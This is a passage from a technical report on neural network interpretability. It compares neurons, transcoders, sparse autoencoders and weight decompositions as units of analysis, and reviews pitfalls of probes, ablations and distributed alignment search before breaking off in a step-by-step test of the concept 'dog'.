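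One way to look for genuine features is to train a dictionary twice from different random starting points and count the units that appear both times. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) did this with transcoders for one layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B. A transcoder is a second network that learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, using a few active units from a large dictionary. Increasing the dictionary from 32,000 units to a million raised the number of recurring units only from 9,800 to 22,000. The layer has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 if a neuron's positive and negative activations count separately. These results therefore give little evidence that the layer has far more features than neurons.

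But it doesn't rule them out. Many of the units that failed to recur had barely moved from their random starting weights, so training may have missed features that the model represents. Phrases are a good reason to expect more features. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect each of 1,500 two-word phrases. For 76% of the phrases, the best transcoder unit responded to the phrase in its most strongly activating text, while the best neuron almost never did. English has far more than 20,480 common phrases, so a layer that represented most of them separately would need to share neurons. However, Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents the extra features that transcoders find.

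### From many features to shared neurons, and back

If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, not every feature can have its own neuron, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* shows using the pigeonhole principle. But this doesn't mean that every neuron is shared. With 1,000 neurons and 1,100 features, a network could give 900 features their own neurons and fit the other 200 into the remaining 100. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues had both dedicated and shared neurons when features were moderately sparse.

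Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, deliberately produced sharing in a network that processes ordinary text. They trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at once, which made most of the neurons easy to interpret. They then trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of these layers.

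To see how the smaller layer represented the original neurons, they measured its average activity when a given original neuron was active. About 20 small-layer neurons accounted for 80% of this activity. By the same 80% measure, each small-layer neuron was associated with about 150 original neurons. One small-layer neuron combined four unrelated patterns, including body parts after the word "own" and expressions of time after "upon".

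The weights support these measurements of activity. Each small-layer neuron's weights resembled a weighted average of the weights of its associated original neurons, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 for a shuffled baseline. This is strong evidence that squeezing features into fewer neurons makes the neurons polysemantic, but it doesn't show that neurons in other language models became polysemantic for the same reason.

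That inference, from polysemantic neurons to superposition, is common but unreliable. In *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Chan describes three ways in which neurons can be polysemantic without it:

- **Features that don't line up with neurons.** As described earlier, perpendicular features can each involve several neurons. A suitable rotation would separate them completely, so researchers wouldn't need a dictionary larger than the layer.
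- **Nonlinear features.** A feature might correspond to something other than a direction. Chan cites a finding that scaling up all the activations in one layer of InceptionV1 changed what later layers represented. If features were simply directions, one would expect scaling to make them stronger without changing which ones were present.
- **Combinations without features.** A network could store items as arbitrary patterns, as in Thorpe's highly distributed code. Chan thinks training is unlikely to produce the known extreme constructions of this kind, which need extraordinarily large or small weights.

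Chan still expects superposition to explain a substantial share of polysemantic neurons, and notes that the success of linear probes suggests most information is linear. But Chan trained small networks on tasks such as computing absolute values, giving them more than enough neurons for each feature to have its own. The networks solved the tasks perfectly and still tended to learn polysemantic neurons.

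### Does a shared neuron have a stable meaning?

Whether a neuron has one meaning depends partly on how broadly we define concepts. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to cats and dogs. It has one meaning if the concept is "mammal" and two if the concepts are species.

Researchers may also fail to recognise what a neuron detects. A comment on Chan's post describes a hypothetical researcher who knows little thermodynamics and is studying a direction that tracks a system's entropy. Its activation rises when the system gets warmer, but also when two separate gases mix, so the researcher concludes that it is polysemantic. Cammarata's *Neural networks are already clean* (2026), which Zhang and colleagues discuss, argues more broadly that seemingly polysemantic neurons often detect one coherent pattern.

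The neuron for vertical rails that Mu and Andreas found is a good example of Cammarata's idea. The phrase neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found are much harder to explain this way, because it is hard to see what "prime factors" and "International Coven" have in common. As with CLIP's spider neuron, researchers need to test any pattern they propose on new inputs.

Some apparent polysemanticity comes from the design of recent language models. Their MLPs are usually gated, which means that each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its input x:

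a = σ(g · x)(u · x)

Here g and u are two sets of input weights. The function σ keeps large positive values of g · x and nearly removes negative ones, so the activation a is strongly positive when the input matches both g and u, and strongly negative when it matches g and the opposite of u. These are different patterns, and Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend treating them as two features. Ranking a neuron's activations by size and ignoring their sign would mix the two and make the neuron look less coherent than it is.

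An automated test measured how coherent neurons are, with positive and negative activations treated separately, by checking how well a unit's activating examples can be told apart from others. Neurons in Gemma 3 4B did about as well as transcoder units on their strongest activations, but noticeably worse across the whole range of activation strengths. Many neurons therefore seem to have a clear meaning when they are very active and a mixture of meanings otherwise.

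Even a highly polysemantic neuron has a stable effect on the units it feeds directly, because its output weights are the same for every input. It may therefore be easier to say what a neuron does than what it represents. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory post about Gemma-2-2B, intervened directly on neurons and found roles, such as selecting the answer or suppressing generic words, more often than clean concepts. The post used only a few families of prompts, so its evidence is suggestive at best.

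### Circuits made of neurons

Shared neurons can still be useful for analysis. If they weren't, explaining a behaviour would take far more neurons than SAE latents, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that it doesn't in Llama 3.1 8B.

The behaviour was subject–verb agreement. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". Let m be the score the model gives the right verb minus the score it gives the wrong one. Arora and colleagues compared four values of m:

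- m(M), for the intact model
- m(C), when only the circuit C works normally and every other unit has its average activation
- m(C̄), when only the circuit's units have their average activations
- m(∅), when all the units have their average activations

They then defined two measures, each averaged over many sentences:

Faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Completeness = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

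A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it reproduces the model's preference on its own, and a completeness of 0, because the rest of the model can't reproduce any of it. Suppose the intact model prefers the right verb by 5 points, and by 1 point when every unit is set to its average. If the circuit alone gives 4.6 and the rest of the model without it gives 1.4, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9 and completeness is (1.4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.1.

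To find circuits, they used 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural. They scored each unit by multiplying the difference in its activation between the two sentences by an estimate of how strongly that activation affected m. They kept the highest-scoring units and tested the circuit on 40 new pairs.

Circuits made from activations inside the MLP were about 100 times smaller than those made from its outputs. Earlier comparisons with SAEs had treated the outputs as neurons. But the outputs are mixtures of the layer's neurons, so those comparisons made neurons look much worse than they are.

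Using the real neurons removed most of SAEs' advantage, and a better way of estimating each unit's effect removed the rest. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the effect over several steps between the two activations. RelP instead holds parts of the nonlinear operations fixed and needs only one backward pass. With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons, or about 0.04% of the model's MLP neurons, were almost perfectly faithful and complete. The number of distinct neurons may be lower, because a neuron that matters at two positions in the sentence counts twice. The pattern was similar in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

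Arora and colleagues also studied how a chat version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to its capital, Austin. They found 257 neurons that contributed to the answer, then picked out 23 with especially meaningful automated descriptions. These fell into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Earlier research had used a type of transcoder to find the same six groups in a different model.

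They then multiplied the activations in each group by a constant. This changed the model's top answer as expected for every group except "state". For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the activation of just one neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the top answer from the capital to the state for most of 50 such questions.

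### Why a small circuit can still have shared neurons

A small circuit shows that a behaviour depends on few neurons, but those neurons may also matter to many other behaviours. In the earlier example of 495 features in 100 neurons, each feature used only five neurons, but the average neuron served about 25 features. The imitation layer that Korznikov and colleagues trained had a similar imbalance. In either network, a search for the circuit behind one feature would find a small set of neurons but wouldn't reveal how many other features use them.

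The test sentences make sharing particularly hard to see because they differ mainly in grammatical number. A neuron that signals both plural subjects and something unrelated would look dedicated to plural subjects. Arora and colleagues found a possible example in the agreement circuit, a neuron with negative activations on plural subjects in English and positive activations on what seem to be Spanish and Portuguese forms of "to be able to". English test sentences could not reveal its response to the Spanish and Portuguese forms.

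The groups in the capital circuit also include neurons that don't closely match the group's name. A neuron in the "Dallas" group responds primarily to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". The single neuron for saying capitals is more promising as a single-neuron code, since changing it has a large and specific effect. But the experiment measured that effect only on questions about capitals. To show that the neuron is dedicated to saying capitals, researchers would need to check which other inputs activate it and whether changing it affects answers unrelated to capitals.

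Two hundred neurons is also a lot for a distinction as simple as singular versus plural. Some may duplicate each other, some may cover different nouns, and others may pass the information from one layer to the next. Faithfulness and completeness can't distinguish these possibilities because they test the whole circuit at once.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe a related problem with removing many components together. Suppose one neuron adds 3 to the right verb's score and another subtracts 3. A circuit that leaves out both can be perfectly faithful, even though ablating just one of them would change the score. The counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues found suggest that partial cancellation is common. In their post about the paper, Bushnaq and colleagues say that such problems cast some doubt on the circuits that most other methods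 find. They prefer a test that searches for the combination of supposedly unimportant components whose removal does the most damage.

This criticism applies to circuits of SAE latents as much as to circuits of neurons, so it doesn't undermine Arora and colleagues' comparison of the two. But it does mean their count of 200 neurons may leave out some that affect the verb. They also acknowledge that reasonably comprehensive circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

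### Are learned features better units?

The main argument for learned features is that they are easier to interpret. The Arabic latent in *Towards Monosemanticity* was much more specific than any neuron, and transcoder units were far better than neurons at isolating phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski also describe a prompt that asks Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red". The prompt activates three polysemantic neurons rather than a single neuron for red, and transcoder units that combine two to four neurons pick out the colour more cleanly.

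But many learned features turn out to be neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared each transcoder unit's input and output weights with those of every neuron in the layer. In 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, a distinct group of units had input and output weights that closely matched those of a single neuron. These units were a small part of most transcoders, but they were active much more often than the rest. In the later layers of Gemma 3 models, they accounted for 58% to 83% of all unit activity.

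The matching units also explained most of what the transcoder got right about the MLP's computation. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how well each transcoder predicted the effect of small changes to the MLP's input. For the layer they studied most closely, the similarity to the real MLP was about 0.3 with either all the units or only those that matched neurons, and about 0.05 with only the others. Ablating the matching units that correspond to a known set of addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B reduced the model's accuracy at addition from 94% to 31%.

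They also kept only the most active neurons in Gemma 3 4B's MLPs. After they trained a small correction to the output, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original model's than when transcoders replaced the MLPs, although transcoders reproduced the MLPs' outputs more accurately. On another measure, which traces contributions through the whole model, some transcoders did better than neurons.

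The best unit of analysis seems to depend on depth. Transcoder units that match neurons are rare in early layers and common from about the middle of the model onwards. This fits Gurnee and colleagues' finding that early layers seem to use shared neurons to recognise phrases. The argument against using neurons as the unit is therefore strongest for early layers, and a researcher studying later layers has good reason to try neurons first.

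Learned features can also be inaccurate even when the correct units are known. Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries on their sparse language model, whose neurons already formed the kind of small active set that dictionaries try to recover. The SAE unit closest to each neuron had an average cosine similarity of only 0.47 with the neuron's output weights, compared with 0.71 for transcoders. The SAE failed to recover the neurons even though its dictionary was large enough to represent every one exactly.

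### Training models with cleaner neurons

Another option is to train the model so that its neurons are easier to interpret. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with a sparse model, which limits neuron activity. They had GPT-4o-mini describe a neuron from examples, then use the description to guess whether the neuron would be active on new text. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. GPT-4o-mini was right 87% of the time for neurons in the sparse model, compared with 61% for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. An ordinary model with as many neurons as the sparse one scored 67%, so most of the benefit came from limiting activity rather than adding neurons.

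Limiting the number of active neurons means a model needs more neurons in total, but the increase may be manageable. From 35 models of different widths, Korznikov and colleagues estimated that reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 required about 2.3 times as many neurons to predict text equally well. They worked only with small models and simple stories. Even a strict limit doesn't guarantee that each neuron will have one meaning, as Bricken and colleagues showed with their example of one neuron and four contexts.

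*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) restricts the weights instead. Korznikov and colleagues describe the resulting circuits as compact and inspectable. If most weights are exactly zero, researchers can list the units that read a neuron, which would make it much easier to distinguish the codes in this report.

Both approaches keep the neuron as the unit of analysis and change the network instead. They can't explain a model already trained in the usual way, but they show that training heavily affects how polysemantic neurons are.

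### Decomposing the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues take a more radical approach and split up a trained model's weights instead of its activations. They write each weight matrix approximately as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

Each piece responds to the input along one direction, v, and writes its output along another, u. The pieces can outnumber the matrix's rows or columns, so the method can separate computations on features in superposition. It can also find computations that several neurons or attention heads carry out together.

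Training balances several goals. The pieces should add up to the original weights, and as few as possible should be necessary on any input. A second network estimates which pieces are necessary at each position in the text. The model's output should stay almost the same when the other pieces are partly or wholly removed, including in combinations that an optimiser selects to change the output as much as possible.

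Decomposing the weights suits the codes in this report more naturally than an SAE does in one respect. An SAE describes the activity in a layer, while the weights determine how later units read that activity. If two downstream units combined the same neurons in different ways, a successful decomposition should show the two combinations as separate pieces of the next weight matrix.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method used about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205 were necessary at each position. The pieces tended to activate on coherent categories of input, and they split general features into specific ones less than transcoders did. But the pieces can be polysemantic too. In some versions, a piece seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether its input was positive or negative, much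 like a gated neuron. Bushnaq and colleagues penalized pieces that were necessary too often, to encourage training to separate such cases.

The decomposition is also far from exact. With all the pieces in place, the model's loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. Keeping only the pieces with any estimated importance raised the loss to 2.94, which the original model reached after about 12% of its training. When the optimiser had 20 steps to find damaging combinations, the output changed moderately, but after 160 steps it barely resembled the original output. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such attacks isn't necessarily desirable, so it is unclear how much of this change is due to a fault in the decomposition.

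The method may also struggle with computations that the model uses all the time. It separates pieces partly by finding inputs on which some are unnecessary, and a reader of the post worried that the most important circuits might be active on too many words for this to work. According to the reply, the method had isolated a mechanism for attending to the previous word, which is used at almost every position, but several circuits in one layer would be hard to separate if the model used all of them everywhere. Researchers can already trace neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, which has over 100 times more parameters than this model, but they have yet to show how well the method works on models that large.

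## Why the encodings are hard to tell apart

One of InceptionV1's neurons responds to left-facing dog heads. It is a good candidate for a single-neuron code for "left-facing dog head", and it is also part of a disjunctive code for "dog head". Both descriptions can be correct because they are about different concepts. But a researcher's choice of dictionary, data or experiment can also change which code a network appears to use, and then at least one of the conflicting descriptions may be wrong.

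### Concepts that don't match the network's own

Researchers can look at downstream units to help decide which concept to use. A unit that responds to heads facing either way uses both the left-facing and right-facing detectors as evidence for "dog head". If another unit used only the left-facing detector, to locate the snout for example, then the network would also be using the narrower concept.

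Sometimes neither concept fits. Zhang and colleagues looked for SAE latents that encode the first letter of a token in Gemma-2-2B. For each letter in each of 36 SAEs, they chose the most selective latent that was active on at least 70% of the letter's tokens. Only 5% of these latents closely matched their letter. More often, the latent was active on nearly all of the letter's tokens, but on 2.7 times as many tokens in total as the letter has.

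A latent that fires on most tokens starting with a given letter, but also on many other tokens, has high recall and low precision for that letter, so it looks polysemantic. But many of the extra tokens had the letter in second place, so "has the letter near the start" describes the latent better than "starts with the letter" plus something unrelated. That description is still rough. Zhang and colleagues tried several simple descriptions of the sets of tokens that activate these latents, and none had a median F1 above 0.65.

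Words with several meanings cause a similar problem. A neuron that is active for both a financial bank and a river bank may just be responding to the word "bank", but standard measures count it as polysemantic. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured this using 407 words with at least two distinct meanings. They compared MLP activations for pairs of sentences that shared a word, a meaning, both or neither, and calculated

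R = (same word only − same meaning only) / (both − neither)

Each term is the average similarity of the activations for that kind of pair. R is positive if sharing a word makes activations more similar than sharing a meaning does. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 to 0.29 with depth but was positive in every layer. Sharing a word also increased similarity more than sharing a meaning did in the other eight models, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters.

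They also identified the GPT-2 neurons that respond most reliably and specifically to each word, without using information about its meaning. Of these neurons, 67.3% barely distinguished the word's two meanings, and only 0.1% distinguished them strongly. For neurons that count as polysemantic by standard measures, about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated them shared a word.

The 57% figure applies only to inputs chosen because they contain words with several meanings, so it is weak evidence about ordinary text. When Ait Hou and Hwa adjusted a standard polysemanticity score to account for shared words, only 6.5% of the neurons flagged as polysemantic in GPT-2's layer 6 lost that label. The average across layers was 10.4%. They describe the correction as conservative, but it leaves most of the polysemanticity unexplained.

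Ablation gave mixed evidence that the model uses different neurons for different meanings. Removing neurons selective for one meaning raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 2.62 on sentences with that meaning and 0.10 on sentences with the other. Removing neurons selective for the other meaning raised perplexity by only 0.55 on sentences with that meaning. This increase is not very convincing, because removing random neurons changed perplexity on the same sentences by a similar amount, lowering it by 0.64.

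The "bank" neuron can be a single-neuron code for the word if later units use it to recognise the word. A later unit that detects river banks has to combine it with different context neurons than a unit that detects financial banks, so the neuron also belongs to a divergent code for the two meanings. Ait Hou and Hwa are right that this is poor evidence of superposition, but the two meanings do share the neuron.

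### How the dictionary changes the answer

Zhang and colleagues also worked out which concepts an SAE's latents can isolate. Imagine each input as a point on a page and each ReLU latent as a straight line, with the latent active on one side. The convex hull of a set of points is the shape inside a rubber band stretched around them. If C is the set of points that have the concept and D is the set of all the others, then:

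- One latent can separate C from D if and only if the convex hulls of C and D don't overlap.
- Several latents that must all be active can separate C from D if and only if the convex hull of C contains no point of D.

If there are infinitely many points, D must also include any point that its members come arbitrarily close to.

A cluster at the edge of the page usually meets the first condition, because one line can separate it from the rest. A cluster in the middle of a ring of other clusters doesn't meet it, because the rubber band around the ring also encloses the middle. But the rubber band around the middle cluster contains no other points, so three or more lines can enclose it.

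Suppose the concept consists of two clusters with an unrelated cluster between them. A rubber band stretched around the concept would also enclose the unrelated cluster, so no set of ReLU latents that must all be active can separate the concept from it. Two latents, one for each half of the concept, could do so if a downstream reader responded to either. The earlier example of dangerously high or dangerously low temperatures has this shape.

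The theory covers intersections of latents, not unions, so finding that a concept needs several latents in this framework isn't evidence for a disjunctive code. Meeting the conditions also means only that suitable latents could exist, not that training would find them.

Zhang and colleagues then trained SAEs on representations of photographs from ten classes and of sentences from reviews with one to five stars. For each of the 15 concepts, they ranked the latents by F1 and measured how well the intersection of the best few matched the concept. With ReLU SAEs, combining several latents gave the best score for 13 of the 15 concepts. In one of these SAEs, combining five latents raised the score for tench, a kind of fish, from 0.446 to 0.768.

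Including Top-K SAEs, which keep only the K largest latent activations, changed the result substantially. A single Top-K latent had the best score overall for 12 of the 15 concepts.

A Top-K latent is active only when its score is among the K highest, so it can respond to two separate regions of the input, which no single ReLU latent can do. For example, if K is 2 and three latents have scores of 1, x + 2 and 2 − x, then at x = 0 the scores are 1, 2 and 2, and the first latent is inactive. At x = −2 and x = 2, one of the other scores falls to 0 and the first latent becomes active. A concept that seems to have its own latent may therefore depend on a comparison among many latents.

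The result also depends on the data used to train the dictionary. When the training photographs included tench, a single Top-K latent matched the class with an F1 of 0.98. When Zhang and colleagues left tench out, the best score was 0.80, from a combination of latents that had learned from other classes. The image network was the same in both cases, so the change from one latent to several is not evidence of how that network encodes tench.

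They also reanalysed feature absorption, in which a general latent is inactive on some inputs because a more specific latent is active instead. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, the latent for tokens that start with S was inactive on 682 such tokens in the test set. A single other latent was active instead on 306 of them. That latent responded to "st" anywhere in a token, including "estanding" and "RestController", and only 56% of the tokens it responded to started with S, so it did not represent a special case of "starts with S".

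This was typical of the 7,067 latents that absorbed part of a letter. None was active mostly on tokens where the general latent was also active, and about half of the tokens they were active on started with other letters. A disjunctive code requires each neuron to be active almost only on the concept, so absorbing latents usually don't qualify.

How often general and specific latents are active together also depends on K, the number of latents that can be active at once. In Top-K SAEs with about 65,000 latents, when a more specific latent for a letter was active, the general one was also active 41% of the time at K = 40, 91% at K = 160 and 99% at K = 640. But at K = 640, the average general latent responded to about nine letters, being active on at least half of each letter's tokens. The same activations in the same model could therefore suggest absorption, a hierarchy or polysemanticity,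 depending on K.

### Narrow data and random networks

A neuron can appear to encode a single concept because the data contain too few other things that activate it. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reported that neurons in the language model BERT could seem to encode one simple concept when they actually encoded something much more complex. The paper attributed this illusion partly to the narrow range of sentences in any one text collection.

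Even a test on new inputs can be too easy if it doesn't reflect how often the concept occurs. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write a rule describing the latent for B. The rule scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 on the whole vocabulary was 0.55. The held-out sample favoured broad rules because it contained a fixed number of tokens from each group, regardless of how common each group was.

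A neuron's precision also rises when the concept is more common in the test data than in ordinary inputs, so a shared neuron can look as if it encodes only that concept.

SAE latents from an untrained network can also get good descriptions. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. Another language model described each latent from examples, then used the description to judge which of the highlighted words in other examples had activated it. At the largest model size, 6.9 billion parameters, latents from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained model.

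In a control, each word received a new random vector every time it appeared, and the resulting latents scored close to chance. A random network can therefore produce latents that are easy to describe if it represents each word consistently, even if it has learned nothing about what the words mean.

Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers may preserve structure that is already in the input. If an input is a mixture of a few features, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

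Wx = (WD)z

The result is a different mixture of the same few features, so an SAE may still be able to find them. In toy experiments, random networks with nonlinearities also seemed to make some inputs easier to decompose sparsely. Heap and colleagues don't know which effect explains the results for language models.

Bricken and colleagues had reported much worse latents when they scrambled a one-layer model. The studies are compatible, since Heap and colleagues also found a larger gap between trained and random models in small models. Heap and colleagues could also tell large trained models from large random ones by measuring how many different tokens activated each latent. Latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens in trained models, but mostly still responded to one or a few in random models.

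A high description score isn't evidence that a model uses a concept. Running the same search on a randomly initialised copy of the model takes little compute and shows how many good matches to expect without learning.

### Probes and patches that mislead

The weights of a probe may be weak evidence of which neurons encode a concept. Suppose two neurons have identical activations, h₁ and h₂, on all the data. Then h₁, h₂ and ½h₁ + ½h₂ are equal on every input. A probe limited to one neuron will use either of them, while a probe with a penalty on squared weights will use both equally. The same two neurons can therefore look like a single-neuron code or a shared direction, depending on the probe's settings.

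A probe can also put a large weight on a neuron that has no information about the concept. Suppose neuron 1 has activation h₁ = c + n, where c is the concept's strength and n is unrelated noise, and neuron 2 has activation h₂ = n. The best probe is h₁ − h₂, which recovers c exactly. The probe uses neuron 2 only to cancel the noise, and downstream neurons may not use it that way, or at all.

Probes are often so accurate that their accuracy reveals little about how a network encodes a concept. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) trained probes on OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code. The task was to distinguish Python keywords and function names used in their normal role from the same words used elsewhere, such as in a comment. Median accuracy was 65.3% on an untrained copy of the model and 99.8% at the first saved training checkpoint. It stayed near 100% from then on, although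 the neurons that responded most strongly to each word continued to change.

Interventions test the network more directly. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), looks for a direction that carries a concept even if no neuron does. For one direction v of length 1, it takes the activations h from one input and h′ from another, and computes

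h_new = h + v(v · (h′ − h))

This swap replaces the part of h that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. Training adjusts v until the swap changes the network's output in the way we would expect if only the concept had changed.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed how such a search can go wrong in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* Here is a small example of the problem, in which the output is the sum of each neuron's activation times its effect:

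| Neuron | Activation without the concept | Activation with the concept | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only neuron 1 encodes the concept in the sense of this report. Neuron 2 correlates with the concept but doesn't affect the output, and neuron 3 could affect the output but is never active. If a researcher copies neuron 1's activity from an input with the concept to one without it, the output rises by 1.

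The direction (0, 1, 1)/√2 excludes neuron 1, but swapping along it adds ½ to each of neurons 2 and 3 and raises the output by ½, because the difference in neuron 2 activates a dormant pathway through neuron 3. Swapping along (1, 1, 1)/√3 adds ⅔ to every neuron and raises the output by 4/3, more than swapping neuron 1 alone does. If training rewards larger effects, it will select this direction over neuron 1 and make a single-neuron code look spread across several neurons.

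In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions by Makelov and colleagues' definition, and they attributed the practical examples to choices in training and evaluation. Whichever side is right about those examples, it is useful to check each neuron in the small example's direction separately. Both neurons fail this check, because changing neuron 2 has no effect and neuron 3 doesn't vary with the concept.

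Distributed alignment search also has trouble distinguishing a disjunctive code from a conjunctive one. If two neurons are both active whenever a dog is present, swapping activations along (1, 1)/√2 changes them together, so an OR reader and an AND reader will both respond. The direction shows which neurons to investigate, but they must be changed separately to find out how the readers combine them.

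### Measuring neurons together

Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025), in *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, developed a method for finding groups of neurons with a joint effect. They treat each neuron as on (1) or off (−1) and write the network's output as a sum of terms for individual neurons and for products of neurons. With two neurons, this is

f = c₀ + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + c₁₂x₁x₂

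The coefficient c₁₂ measures the joint effect. If a reader outputs 1 when it detects the concept and −1 when it doesn't, the coefficients are:

| Reader | c₀ | c₁ | c₂ | c₁₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | ½ | ½ | ½ | −½ |
| AND | −½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

OR and AND have joint effects of the same size but opposite sign. A downstream reader that only adds the two activations has no joint effect, so c₁₂ = 0 doesn't rule out the simple kind of disjunctive code defined earlier.

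A layer with n neurons has 2ⁿ possible terms, far too many to calculate. Reing and colleagues adapted an algorithm that estimates the combined size of many terms at once and discards those that are too small. They also exclude neurons that only repeat information from others in the group, and record which neurons are interchangeable.

The method is most limited when neurons are interchangeable. If two neurons are always on together or off together, x₁x₂ is always 1, and the data can't distinguish between the three readers in the table. One of the paper's examples has five neurons and only four observed patterns. The output equals x₃ in all four, but it also equals x₄ and x₁x₂. The method sets the output to zero for patterns that never occur, which makes the calculation possible but provides no evidence about what the network would do with them.

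It can still show how training changes a representation. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, more dropout led to smaller groups and more interchangeable neurons. This supports Morcos and colleagues' suggestion that dropout makes networks more likely to copy information.

Reing and colleagues then used the method to choose groups of neurons to ablate in a language model that classifies emotions. Ablating at least one of the groups altered the classification 32.4% of the time. For one sentence, ablating neuron 700 alone altered the classification, but ablating it along with neurons 436 and 744 did not. Testing only neuron 700, or only the group, would not have revealed that these neurons counteract one another. Such disagreements occurred in only 0.96% of cases, though many of the agreements may have been cases in which the classification never changed.

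Another weakness is that lists of "concept neurons" usually come without any estimate of noise, which Wilam's calibrated profiles provide. For a Python `for` loop, the method generates one set of programs with real loops and another with the word "for" elsewhere. It measures how much each neuron's activation differs on average between the two sets, relative to how much it normally varies at similar positions in code. It then repeats the measurement with new programs to estimate how much of the result is noise.

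Wilam compared the 5% of neurons that responded most to each construct. Repeated measurements of `for` loops gave sets that overlapped by 87%, while random sets would overlap by 5%. The sets for `for` loops and Python comprehensions, which also use the word "for", overlapped by about 25%. The sets for indented and unindented loops, which the model represents with different tokens, overlapped by 49%. The neurons therefore don't simply follow the word or its grammatical role.

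On an untrained copy, the overlap between repeated measurements was typically about 28%, compared with 84% early in training, so this method distinguishes trained networks from random ones. Zeroing the top 5% of neurons also increased the model's prediction error more than zeroing random neurons did for 14 of 16 constructs at the end of training. But changing how the method defined a neuron's normal variation changed which neurons were in the top 5%. Coarser definitions typically produced sets that overlapped with the originals by 73% to 87%.

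This is strong evidence that related concepts share some neurons and not others, as expected in a divergent code. But the method always selects 5% of the model's neurons, or 7,373, so it can't establish how many are necessary. Wilam also removed them all at once, which doesn't show how later parts of the network combine them.

### When sparse coding finds the right features

If researchers could recover a network's features exactly, they could at least see which neurons each feature uses. Klindt, O’Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, bring together theories about when this is possible. The activations must be a linear mixture of the features, h = Φz, and few features may be active at once. The 2025 preprint by Klindt and colleagues gives the required number of neurons M as

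M > O(K log(N/K))

where N is the total number of features and K is the largest number active together. For a million features with 20 active, K log(N/K) is about 216, ignoring constant factors.

This guarantee assumes that the directions in Φ are known and suitably arranged. The directions for the six concepts in four neurons aren't suitably arranged, because some pairs of concepts produce identical activations, so no method can tell those pairs apart. In a real network, researchers also have to learn the directions from the activations.

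SAEs are also limited by their encoder, which picks features in one step, with a weighted sum and a nonlinearity, while full sparse coding searches for the best small set of features for each input. More complex encoders recover features better. Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that the SAE's encoder is too simple for optimal recovery, even when full sparse coding would succeed. They suggest that this may partly explain why SAEs trained on the same model often find different features.

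It is also uncertain whether real networks meet the first condition. Klindt and colleagues cite a theorem that certain classifiers represent the underlying features linearly, but it assumes perfect training, a particular data-generating process, and as many dimensions as features. Superposition usually involves fewer dimensions than features, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the case where researchers most need sparse coding.

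Even if sparse coding recovered a network's features perfectly, they wouldn't always show how the network encodes a concept, so researchers would still have to examine how later units read the neurons. If a network has one neuron for spaniels and another for terriers, sparse coding may return a feature for each and none for dogs, although a later unit responds to either. If two neurons duplicate each other, sparse coding will return one feature that uses both, whether a later unit responds when either is active or only when both are.

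### Testing one concept

These methods work best together. The steps below apply them to the concept "dog" in an image network, starting with the tests that take less work. The steps rely on the predictions and the logic of ablation set out earlier.

1. **Choose the concepts and data.** Before looking at any neurons, define "dog", some narrower concepts such as "left-facing dog", and some similar ones such as "wolf". Use separate images for choosing neurons and for testing them, and keep the concepts at realistic frequencies.

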